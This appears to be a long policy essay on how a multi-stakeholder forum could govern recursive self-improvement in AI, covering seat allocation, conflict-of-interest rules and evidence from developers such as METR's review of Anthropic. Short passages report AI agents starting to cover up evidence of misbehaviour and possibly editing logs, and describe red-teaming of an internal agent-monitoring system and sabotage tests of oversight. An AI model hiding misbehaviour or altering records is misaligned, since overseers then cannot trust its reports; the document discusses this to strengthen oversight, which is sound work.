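Countries without frontier developers will live with the results and have had little say. In November 2026 the United Nations and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the UN's first global dialogue on AI in July had never taken part in a debate on AI before. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that a developer should pay if its agent hacks a Barbadian bank, and that buyers should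 insist on the right to switch a system off. Her second demand would use the leverage that such countries have as customers, which is greater if they buy together. They also bring evidence of problems that developers tend to miss. For example, a member of the UN's scientific panel told the summit that models perform much worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles.

However, their priorities may pull the discussion away from recursive self-improvement. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* that AI risks arise wherever people deploy AI without adequate safeguards, not only at the frontier. A delegate from a country where few people can use AI may reasonably care more about access than about the pace of research in California, and a pause that delayed cheap medical advice would do that country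 some harm.

### Independent experts, campaigners and lay people

Academics and independent evaluators can check what companies claim. They may gain grants, influence and access to models, but they can lose that access if they annoy the company that provides it. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, warn that evaluators cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government, when developers engage them and set the thresholds they work to (2026).

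Unions can say which jobs would change first and what help workers would need, and they could win that help as part of an agreement. About eight in ten American adults want the government to make protecting workers a high priority, according to the poll reported by the Los Angeles Times. Rights groups can show how a surveillance system or a verification scheme might harm people its designers overlooked. Campaigners propose options that companies would rather leave out. In September 2026, for instance, three organisations used AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) to urge governments to limit recursive self-improvement, and Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, called for immediate limits on behalf of the Future of Life Institute. Campaign groups risk losing their supporters' trust if they sign a weak compromise.

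None of these groups can stand in for the public. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a poll in which very few Americans wanted to stop AI completely, though many wanted to slow it down, so a campaigner for a permanent ban speaks for a minority. Organisers can choose lay people by lottery, and these participants have no employer or members to answer to on the subject. They contribute a judgement about which risks are worth taking, and could waste a good deal of time if nobody acts on it.

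A forum on recursive self-improvement should deliberately invite sceptics, because people who think a danger is imaginary rarely volunteer to discuss it. Some sceptics expect the trend to stall, while others accept the trend but question its cause. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) reports that critics of METR's study on Anthropic, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers speaking for themselves, pointed to missing data or to Anthropic's spending on computing, which was growing even faster than its models' capabilities. If spending explains the progress, a rule on AI research agents would not address the cause. The critics may be right, but developers' staff should not fill all the seats for sceptics, because their employers would benefit if the forum decided there was nothing to regulate.

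### What 25 researchers said

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 people and interviewed 25 AI researchers. The group was small, but larger than the eight and five in two earlier interview studies. They found seven participants by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through links to relevant workshops at two large machine-learning conferences, and ten through professional contacts and recommendations. They also asked participants to suggest people who might disagree with them.

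The interviews took place in August and September 2025, lasted 40 to 60 minutes each and followed 14 core questions. Participants first described how AI might speed up AI research and whether the process could reinforce itself. They then predicted whether companies would release such systems or keep them for their own use. The last part covered risks, remedies and "red lines", meaning limits that, if crossed, should prompt a strong response from developers or governments.

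Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They worried that it would amplify other risks (18 interviews), that society would adapt too slowly (17) and that it would concentrate power (six). Only two clearly dismissed the idea of recursive self-improvement, but 16 raised technical doubts about explosive growth. These numbers overlap, so at least some participants consider the risk grave and also doubt explosive growth, and sorting participants into believers and sceptics would misdescribe them.

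The paper gives two figures for how many respondents expected companies to keep their most capable research systems to themselves. The figure is 17 of 25 in the abstract, but 10 of the 20 who answered clearly in the results section, where four others expected public release and six gave mixed answers. The second figure is safer to quote because it comes with a breakdown.

Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas. Everyone interviewed at a frontier company said that colleagues regularly discussed the subject. One PhD student said that raising it in a university could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Each side had a plausible explanation for why the other was wrong. A company researcher said that insiders had watched several years of objections turn out to be false.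 More sceptical participants said that companies have reason to exaggerate because they answer to investors, and that people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to leave a university for a company.

Some of the difference may come from seniority. Five of the nine academics were PhD students, whereas all seven people at frontier companies were research scientists. The sample leans towards people who find the subject interesting, because the search terms included "intelligence explosion" and 157 invited people did not take part. Field alone drew up the categories, and Anthropic's Claude sorted the answers for the charts. The interviews took place just before the period in which METR found that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed, and some doubters may have changed their minds since. Twenty out of 25 is therefore a poor estimate of what AI researchers in general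 believe, and Field and colleagues do not claim that the figure represents the whole field.

The study is more useful as a warning that the choice of participants can affect what a panel concludes. A panel drawn only from companies would probably agree quickly that the path to full recursive self-improvement is clear, while one drawn only from universities might spend its eight weeks debating whether to take the subject seriously. Country may matter too. A professor from China said that people there tend to think an intelligence explosion is years away and that Chinese companies mostly want to build products and make money. One professor's impression is weak evidence, as the paper acknowledges, but it suggests that Chinese participants could disagree with Americans about the facts as well as about who should slow down.

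### Whom the public trusts

In a survey by Fathom (2025), 56% of Americans trusted independent experts to govern AI, 50% trusted technology companies and 35% trusted the federal government. People also seem to separate writing rules from checking whether companies follow them. Gallup found that 54% wanted the government to write the rules, 53% wanted companies to write them jointly and only 16% would let each company write its own, but 72% wanted independent experts to test systems for safety.

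Trust is lower when the question is about the leaders of AI companies. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in these leaders, including 45% who had none. The gap between this result and Fathom's 50% may reflect the wording, since "technology companies" covers many firms that people like. The incidents of summer 2026, when AI agents broke into real organisations, may also have reduced trust. In the same poll, 86% supported requiring developers to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down.

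Trust in government depends heavily on who is in office. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 67% of respondents had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI well. Between 2024 and 2026, that share fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. A forum that relied on one administration for its authority could lose the trust of many of one party's supporters after the next election.

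Stanford HAI (2026) reports that 31% of Americans trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed, compared with an average of 54% and a high of 81% in Singapore. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) found that a median of 53% of people across 25 countries trusted the European Union to regulate AI, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. The United States and China would have to agree on any slowdown, and both are trusted less than the European Union, which is a good reason to let other countries observe their negotiations.

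These polls were about AI rules in general, so they are weak evidence of how people would react to a particular forum on recursive self-improvement. They also used the flattering phrase "independent experts" without naming anyone, and trust could drop once people learned that one of the experts used to work for OpenAI. The results support strict rules on independence more clearly than they support leaving the decision to experts.

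### Dividing sixty seats

Suppose a forum has 60 seats and adopts a proposal when 75% of members support it. A proposal then needs 45 votes, so 16 opponents can block it. If no interest holds more than 15 seats, none can block a proposal alone. The division below stays within that limit, though other divisions would too.

| Group | Seats | Main reason for the seats |
|---|---|---|
| US frontier developers | 3 | Knowledge, power to carry out or block |
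| Chinese frontier developers | 3 | Knowledge, power to carry out or block |
| Open-weight developers | 2 | Power to carry out or block |
| Employees of developers | 2 | Knowledge |
| Chip and cloud suppliers | 2 | Power to carry out or block |
| US and Chinese ministries, legislators and security agencies | 6 | Power to carry out or block |
| Public AI safety institutes | 3 | Knowledge |
| Countries without frontier developers | 6 | Affected |
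| Academics and independent evaluators, including at least three sceptics | 9 | Knowledge |
| Unions, rights groups and campaigners | 9 | Affected |
| Lay people | 15 | Affected |

A group at the limit of 15 seats needs only one ally to block a proposal. The table therefore gives the industry 12 seats, counting employees and suppliers, so that it would need four allies. Even if all three American officials sided with it, the industry would be one vote short of blocking a proposal. The 15 lay members are less of a concern, since no organisation tells them how to vote and they are unlikely to all vote the same way.

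Which participants count as a single interest depends on the proposal. On chip exports, they are likely to divide by nationality. Americans could hold eight industry seats, three government seats and one safety institute seat, 12 in all. At most three of the 33 seats for academics, campaigners and lay people could then go to Americans without giving one country a veto. Organisers should do this count for each likely dispute before they send out invitations, because participants may resist giving up their seats afterwards.

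Absences can give a single group a veto. If eight members are missing and the rule is 75% of those present, a proposal needs 39 of 52 votes, so 14 opponents can block it and the 15 lay members have a veto. If the rule stays at 45 votes, eight opponents are enough, because each absence counts as a no vote. The simplest remedy is to appoint a substitute for each member from the same group and have the substitutes attend from the start.

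One objection to giving the companies so few votes is that the other 48 members could pass a proposal that every company opposes, and the companies might then ignore it. This is a fair objection if no law requires them to comply, so the forum should publish each vote by group to show readers whether the companies support a proposal. A proposal they support could become an agreement fairly soon, but one passed over their objections would depend on legislators to put it into force.

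### Rules for people with something to gain

Everyone with useful knowledge of frontier AI seems to have worked for an organisation with a stake in it. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues for slowing down now. He sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee, and runs a research group, the Alignment Research Center. He also advises CAISI, the US government's main AI agency, where he was head of safety until 2026. He could therefore fill a seat for a developer, a public institute or an independent researcher. His call for a slowdown does not seem to serve OpenAI's commercial interests, but the forum cannot rely on guessing which members are independent-minded. It should assign each person to a group by their strongest financial or legal tie, which would give Christiano one of the industry's 12 seats.

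Before the first session, members should disclose their jobs, shares, grants, contracts and advisory posts from the past three years, and the organisers should publish the list. The rule has to cover campaigners and academics too, because a university laboratory may depend on computing power donated by a developer, or a campaign group on a donor who wants a ban.

The forum should be paid for from a common fund, with no donor contributing more than perhaps a fifth. The fund should pay lay members for their time and cover travel and technical advisers for small delegations, which would otherwise face company teams with far more staff. It would be unwise to wait for someone else to pay for this, because even existing proposals lack named backers. Guterres has proposed a global fund to help countries build their AI capacity, with an initial target of about $3 billion, but Berliner Zeitung reports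 that the Bridgetown declaration names no donors.

Members should recuse themselves, or step aside because of a personal stake, only when a decision concerns their own organisation in particular, such as whether their company has met the conditions for resuming training. A substitute with no tie to that company can vote instead. Almost every proposal on recursive self-improvement would affect developers' revenue, so a broader rule would all but exclude the industry from voting. It would also leave 48 voters, of whom 13 could block a proposal, so the lay members would again have a veto.

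Employees who speak need protection from their employers. Field and colleagues made their participants anonymous by default, let them skip questions and showed them their quotations before publication. That works for an interview but may fail in a forum. If only six people know about a training run, their employer could easily guess which of them described it. Each developer should therefore promise in writing, before it takes its seats, not to dismiss or sue anyone who gives honest evidence on agreed subjects, or cancel their unvested shares. Employees should have a lawyer whom the company does not pay, and a confidential way to report details that would help a rival or a hacker. If a company refuses to sign, its seats should go to another developer.

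### A few experts or a broad forum

There is a serious case for a small expert group. Twelve specialists can meet within a week, while recruiting a balanced forum of 60 takes months. A small group can also review confidential evidence more safely. METR's redacted report showed that some of the best evidence could help other developers go faster, and every extra reader makes a leak more likely. Competence matters too, because a badly written technical rule could block harmless research or miss dangerous research.

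The argument from competence is the easiest of these to overstate. Field and colleagues' participants were all informed about AI research, and they still disagreed about whether red lines were a good idea. A small group can avoid such disagreement by inviting only people who already agree, but then its agreement is worth less.

Expert agreement may not persuade the public either. IPS Journal's *Tech's own goal* cites a survey in which about 88% of scientists considered genetically modified food safe, while the share of Americans who agreed fell to 37% by 2014 and 27% by 2020. It argues that trust depends on confidence in the institutions that develop and regulate a technology, as well as on views of its safety and benefits. Many things shaped opinion about food, and nobody has shown that wider participation would have changed it. Still, the comparison is a reason not to assume that people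 will accept a decision because specialists made it.

Landemore and Tang offer another argument for broad participation, based on rivals rather than the public. They compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a problem in game theory in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, but each can leave at any time to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Everyone prefers the stag, so a hunter leaves only out of fear that someone else will. On this view, developers and states need assurance more than punishment, and it has to come from an observer they all believe. A private group of American companies could not provide that assurance to Beijing. The argument depends on every party preferring a shared slowdown to winning, though. A credible observer will not be enough if even one powerful party would rather win, and President Trump's public statements suggest that he would.

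Broad participation alone does not produce commitments. The Bridgetown summit brought together more than 250 participants and ended with a political appeal, but Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of a pledge from Washington or Beijing. The hosts had not set out to write binding rules, so this was hardly a failure. The better arrangement is a broad forum that elects a small group of its members to see secret evidence and draft technical rules. The group would work quickly and report its disagreements, and the whole forum would vote. This gives up some speed and secrecy, which seems worthwhile for a decision that people outside the industry could accept.

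### Participation as cover

A company or government can also consult widely on a decision it has already made, then point to the consultation when anyone complains. Rose (2026), who supports public consultation and worked on it at Meta, writes in *Toward Representative AI Governance* that many of the early experiments in public input on AI after ChatGPT's release were treated as "nice to have" and ended up separate from the real work of governance.

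Anthropic's record leaves it open to this charge. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic rewrote its safety policy before its June appeal, leaving the company much less constrained by its own rules. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said at the time that stopping alone while competitors continued would not help anyone. A critic could say that Anthropic replaced a promise it could keep by itself with one that depends on everybody else, while a defender could say that it learned why promises made alone fail and asked for help with the real problem. Both accounts fit what Anthropic has said. When it announced its conversations in June, it did not name any of its own decisions that they could change.

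A forum's dates are the easiest thing to check. If a developer has already booked the computing power for its next training run and told investors when to expect the model, a forum on whether to train it has probably come too late. A narrow question is another warning sign, as when a company invites people to discuss how to label AI-written research but not whether to automate research. Outsiders can also check who left. If the sceptics and campaigners have resigned and the final report omits their reasons, its consensus means very little.

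A convener can answer the charge of bad faith in advance by naming a decision that is still open, the date on which it will decide, and a result that would change its mind. It should promise a written response to each recommendation within a fixed period. Members who disagree should be able to publish a minority report and remove their names from the main one. Rejecting some advice does not prove bad faith, since a legislature or a company may have good reasons. But if a developer accepts every recommendation that requires no sacrifice and rejects every one that would slow it down, people have good grounds to decline its next invitation.

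## Giving participants evidence they can check

Frontier developers produce most of the evidence about how far AI has taken over AI research, and they decide how much of it to publish. Participants in a forum on recursive self-improvement would want to know the share of research that AI has automated, how much computing power goes to experiments directed by AI, and the extent to which better models come from ideas that AI generated. The industry does not report any of these systematically, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a 2026 paper by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues for the research institute RAND.

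Information that companies publish can be accurate but still misleading. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said it was less sure of this than before because its models now scored too high on its most concrete tests for those tests to register further gains. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compares the public statement with the private version of the report, which METR read. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said that a factor above two was plausible.

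METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone who read only the public version would have thought Anthropic was safely below a twofold speed-up, while someone who read both would have thought it was close to one and perhaps past it.

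### What the companies count

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index sorts the company's research work by how much AI contributes, using a scale from the research group Epoch AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that in August AI at least "collaborates" on more than 90% of the work, including the 26% that it leads. Anthropic's own models assign the ratings, and they may rate AI's part too generously. However, the AI-led share was under 1% in February, and it would have been about 5% if the models mistook human-led work for AI-led work even one time in twenty. A constant bias therefore explains little of the rise, though a change of rating model between the two months might explain more.

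A harder problem is that AI's share of the work does not measure its share of the progress. In presenting a survey of AI use, METR (2026) warned that people with AI tools take on extra tasks that would not have been worth their time if AI couldn't do them quickly. Suppose a team does 100 tasks by hand, then uses AI for 35 small tasks it would otherwise have skipped. In an index that counts every task equally, AI now leads 26% of the work (35 of 135 tasks), although it has taken over none of the original tasks. Participants should ask how Anthropic weights tasks, and ask for outsiders to rate a few hundred randomly chosen tasks without seeing the models' ratings.

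OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median member of its research organisation used more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges developers, and that agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this ratio shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Eight hours spent on a dead end count as much as eight hours spent finding a serious bug. Experiments per experimenter also reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had grown significantly too.

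Two of OpenAI's other findings are better evidence of who directs the work. Very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning, and more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Both findings have weaknesses. Planning takes few words, so a decision that sets a team's direction for a month would add little to a count of text. For the second finding, an AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and the analysis left out tasks with an uncertain outcome.

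Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but cautioned that this overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR concluded from this figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, assuming each line of code was as good and as concise as before. He added that colleagues at METR disagree and that Claude had checked his mathematics but no other person had.

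Staff give much higher estimates when asked directly. The Indian Express reports that users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimate that they are about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. An earlier claim of a fourfold gain had already drawn doubts. On one literal reading, given in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, that claim means Anthropic would willingly give up AI if every technical employee could instead do four hours' work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. The essay considers a gain of that size very unlikely. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions.

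Controlled experiments that compare the same kind of work with and without AI would normally settle such a dispute, but they are becoming harder to run because people refuse to work without AI. In a February update on its experiment, METR (2026) reported that 30% to 50% of developers were holding back some tasks for this reason. The experiment therefore missed tasks on which AI helps most, and its estimate was probably too low. When participants see a large number from a survey and a small one from an experiment, the true value probably lies between them, but not necessarily halfway.

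### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR's study of Anthropic is stronger evidence because outsiders analysed the company's internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the work for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, and held about 15 interviews. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the nonprofit is funded by donations and takes no payment from developers, though they give it free use of their models.

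METR's figure of 1.9 comes from an index that combines many benchmark scores. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but that covers only the uncertainty within one method of analysis. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other analysis choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that adding other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 extends from almost no change to Anthropic making nearly three years' worth of progress, at its earlier pace, in one year.

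According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two explanations for the 1.4. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have understated their abilities, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The first would mean that some of the apparent acceleration comes from a starting point that was set too low. METR judges overall that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled, and would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. A forum should quote that range, not 1.9 alone.

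The case for acceleration also depends on models that the public cannot use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz observes that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that progress jumped once and otherwise continued at the same pace. He thinks scores from the internal models rule this out. Anthropic could file those scores with a forum's secretariat now, and outsiders could repeat the tests when it releases the models. This would not help with models the company never releases.

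METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR also published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see roughly where the gaps are, which they could not do with Anthropic's August report.

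The METR finding most relevant to deliberation about the future is one of the hardest to check. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail, and Anthropic redacted the analysis.

### Evaluators who stay

An outside study goes out of date quickly, while an embedded evaluator could follow the work as it changes. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted by ETV Bharat, says METR's study began well before Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators and is separate from it, but illustrates why they are a good idea. METR reports a shorter example at OpenAI, where one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks in 2026 attacking the company's internal system for monitoring AI agents and found several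 new vulnerabilities.

These examples support the claim that outsiders with good access learn things that a company does not publish. They are weaker evidence for permanent posts because both projects had an end date. An evaluator who stays for a year needs daily cooperation from staff and may come to think of them as colleagues. Financial auditors face the same pressure. Rotating evaluators would reduce it, but some expertise would be lost.

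Access also does little for the public if evaluators cannot publish what they find. The important terms, both for them and for the outside auditors in the White House accord, are who selects them, who can dismiss them and what they may say without permission. A forum could ask each developer to let its evaluators answer a few fixed questions in public, even if everything else stays secret. One might be "Did AI choose the direction of any project that contributed to the latest model?" A yes or no would help rivals little, though the question would need a definition of "choose".

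### Reports on the whole company

Regular reports in a common format would let participants compare developers, which they cannot do when each company uses its own measure. The reports could use the three gaps that Sarma and colleagues identify as headings. Computing power is probably the easiest to audit, since companies already track it to manage their costs. The origin of ideas is the hardest, because if a researcher picks one of a model's forty suggestions and it works, both have contributed, and the company could credit whichever suits it. The reports should therefore include a few worked cases along with the percentage.

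OpenAI's data show why a report has to cover everything a company runs. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. A report on Astra alone would have suggested a steep slowdown, but the total had hardly changed. OpenAI pointed this out itself, and the company supports legally requiring companies to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement.

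Participants also need to know whether a company's checks on its AI are effective. *Comprehension Audits* summarises proposals by Chan and colleagues for measuring this. In "oversight red-teaming", a company directs an AI system to sabotage an experiment and sees whether the company's normal checks catch the sabotage. In a retrospective, the company examines past defects, including how serious they were, how long people took to find them and how much review the work had received. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that retrospectives reveal problems late. Red-teaming can reveal them earlier, but only for the kinds of sabotage that somebody thought to try.

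All these reports depend on accurate records. Sarma and colleagues warn that research agents already have insider-level access to a developer's code, data and models, and METR wrote in October that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. An agent with enough access could alter the logs that show how much it did. A reporting rule should therefore require logs that agents cannot edit, and an outsider should test whether agents can edit them.

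### Examining the people

None of these measures shows whether anyone at the company understands the research. *Comprehension Audits*, by Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, proposes testing this by examining the staff, much as a university examines a doctoral candidate. Independent auditors would choose an important piece of work, such as a change to how the company trains a model, and question the people responsible for it, who could not use AI during the session. The team would pass if its members together understood all the key aspects of the work.

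Staff would need to thoroughly understand the design, how the code behaves and how they did the work, and to know the findings well. They would not need to explain why the model behaves as it does, since nobody in the field can fully do that. If they fell short of this standard, they would have to stop developing that piece of work, and any release that relied on it, until they had met it. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its authority to release anything.

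Some evidence suggests that such audits would find problems. Bodkin and colleagues quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying he barely looks at raw code any more. They also found more code and fewer human review comments per line in leading open-source AI projects. But fewer comments could also mean cleaner code, and open-source projects are not frontier developers.

The number of audits would matter, especially if few projects were poorly understood. If nobody understood 10% of a company's projects, 20 audits chosen at random would have an 88% chance of including at least one of them. If the share were 2%, the chance would be only 33%. Auditors would improve the odds by choosing the most consequential work. Audits would be better at detecting a lack of real supervision than at confirming that it exists. Passing would not prove that people direct the research, because a team can learn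 to explain a decision that a model made.

### Compiling the evidence file

An editorial panel should compile the forum's evidence into one file, instead of having companies give a series of presentations. Seven editors would be enough. They could be two experts who expect full automation soon, two who doubt it, a statistician, someone used to explaining risk to lay readers, and a chair with no ties to the industry. Developers would supply documents and point out factual errors, but would have no say in the text. An editor who rejects a claim should write the objection personally, so that nobody has to rely on an opponent's summary of it.

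Each claim in the file needs a date and a note of who has been able to check it. Anyone can test some claims, others rest on data that named outsiders have seen, and others rest on the developer's word. METR's figure of 1.9 is in the second group, and OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent workdays is in the third. OpenAI's figure may still be right, but the note lets a nurse or a bus driver on the panel see how much they have to trust OpenAI to accept it.

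The public version should contain every conclusion, even where the supporting evidence is secret. That evidence would go into a confidential annex, open only to the small group that the forum elects. Nobody who works for a developer or owns shares in one should read it, since a rival's engineer could use what it contains. The readers would study the annex in a secure room and publish whether it supports, contradicts or leaves open each public claim that relies on it. If such readers had seen both versions of Anthropic's August report, they would probably have marked "not yet by a factor of 2" as open. Other members would then have learned the most important fact about the private version, that it didn't settle this claim, without seeing a confidential number.

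Clearance is the weak point of this arrangement. If the US government decides who may read the annex, it will presumably exclude Chinese delegates, who would then have to rely on Americans' accounts of American companies. If state secrets were kept out of the annex, confidentiality contracts could cover the commercial secrets without any government's approval. Some developers would still refuse to show anything to a delegate from a rival state, and the file should include those refusals.

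The public version should include a record of what a developer withheld and why. METR's account of its study, as Mowshowitz quotes it, is detailed enough to show what such a record might look like.

| What Anthropic withheld | Who could not see it | What readers still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of possible bottlenecks | The public | METR saw no significant bottleneck for the next 12 months, but was not confident |
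| Detailed description of the data METR used | The public | A summary list of the kinds of data |
| Some information Anthropic considered too sensitive | METR and the public | A small number of such cases exist |
| Particularly sensitive interview topics | METR, in its interviews, and the public | The agreed scope of the interviews left them out |

Anthropic's worry about speeding up its rivals becomes a weaker reason to withhold information as the information ages, so each entry should include a date when the panel will ask for the information again. The information that Anthropic withheld from METR deserves the most attention, because no outsider can tell whether it would have changed the findings.

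Participants also need a way to pursue questions that the editors did not think of. Any ten members of a 60-seat forum could have the right to call a witness, and could ask for the person who produced a figure instead of a company spokesperson. They could also submit written questions, with two weeks for a reply. This is a modest demand, since METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions about its February report. If a developer refused to answer, the file would include the question and the refusal. A government convener could go further, and Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. The forum should fix the number of hearing days at the start so that members can't use witnesses to delay a vote.

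### Writing up a disputed claim

The claim that AI causes about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration would be a hard test for the editors. METR offers the figure as a guess and calls it substantially uncertain. But it is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models does not explain the acceleration.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a different kind of computing power matters. R&D compute runs the experiments that tell researchers which ideas work. If AI helps staff produce more ideas, the company has a strong incentive to buy more R&D compute to test them. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which labour includes the work of both people and AI:

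software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If labour and R&D compute both double, the extra labour multiplies the rate of progress by 2^0.55, or about 1.46, and the extra compute by 2^0.45, or about 1.37, which together double it. Measured by the exponents, labour accounts for 55% of the gain. AI's share falls below half if hiring more people accounts for even a tenth of labour's contribution. These inputs are invented, but Tadepalli also arrives at a share below 50%.

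Part of the dispute is about what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought the extra compute only because AI had made it worth buying, then none of the acceleration in this example would have happened without AI, and all of it could be called "due to AI". If a regulator had capped R&D compute and left the AI agents alone, progress would still have reached 1.46 times the old rate. The first calculation suits someone who wants to know everything AI has caused, but choosing between a limit on agents and a limit on compute requires the second. Tadepalli argues that his result favours rules that restrict R&D compute.

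It would be false balance to give "AI is the cause" and "compute is the cause" a page each, as if experts were split over whether AI matters. Tadepalli's argument starts from the assumption that AI has made researchers more productive. It would be false consensus to write that experts attribute 80% of the acceleration to AI. Counting experts on each side would not help much either, because METR saw confidential data and Tadepalli offers an equation that anyone can check, and these are different kinds of support. An entry in the file might read:

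Anthropic's models have probably improved faster since October 2025, and AI has probably contributed a good deal to this acceleration. METR, which saw confidential data, guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it, but is very unsure. Karthik Tadepalli puts the share below 50% because he counts the growth in computing power for experiments separately. Anthropic knows how fast that computing power has grown and could narrow the disagreement by publishing the figure. AI's share matters much more for choosing between limits on AI agents and limits on computing power than for deciding whether rules are needed at all.

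Before publishing the entry, the editors should show it to METR and Tadepalli. Both should recognise their own position in it, even if they don't like the entry, and the editors should print any requested correction they decline to make. If Anthropic will not publish the figure for R&D compute, it could put the figure in the annex, whose readers could report whether it better fits METR's estimate or Tadepalli's.

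## Running talks among companies, governments, researchers and civil society

Even when an evidence file gives everyone the same facts to argue about, people who work for rivals rarely speak frankly when they first meet. A company's policy chief won't admit in front of a competitor that her employer could accept a three-month delay, and a campaigner may not want his supporters to hear him say that some automated research is harmless. Diplomats and mediators have developed methods for handling this problem, most of which need only small changes to suit talks on recursive self-improvement.

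### Before the first session

Some weeks before the talks, a facilitator with no stake in the outcome interviews each participant privately for about an hour. The facilitator asks what result they could not accept, what evidence would change their mind and whose permission they would need before agreeing to anything. The answer to the last question shows whether a company's representative can speak for it.

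Interviews can also uncover common ground that public argument hides. In November 2026 the Future of Life Institute publicised a statement urging people to curb Anthropic's political influence, signed by the psychologist Steven Pinker and a co-founder of Hugging Face, among others. The institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, said the company should immediately stop its drive for recursive self-improvement. Amodei considers a stop infeasible and undesirable, but he also writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. A facilitator could ask Anthropic privately what would convince it of that, and ask Aguirre what would convince him that work could resume. Their answers might be far apart, but both would be about evidence, which might give the two something to discuss. The facilitator might also learn that some signatories will not attend talks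 that Anthropic pays for.

Many of these talks use the Chatham House Rule. Participants may use what they hear, but may not reveal who said it or who else was there. This lets an engineer describe a near miss without being named in the press. However, the rule doesn't protect the information itself. If an OpenAI researcher explains why a training method failed, a competitor in the room may save months of work without breaking the rule. The facilitator should therefore keep such details out of general sessions. When they are unavoidable, the facilitator should announce a stricter rule that bars participants from using what they hear. Final positions should be on the record, since otherwise a company could weaken a proposal anonymously and still refuse to support it.

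Companies also need legal protection. In the Tribune opinion piece *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving*, the writer asks whether US antitrust law might prevent large competitors from colluding to restrict production. A joint slowdown could look much like such collusion. A competition lawyer should attend every session that includes rival companies and stop any discussion of prices, customers or launch dates. Advising a government on a trigger is probably also safer for the companies than promising each other to observe one, although a slowdown may eventually depend on such promises.

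### Rehearsing a crisis and drafting one text

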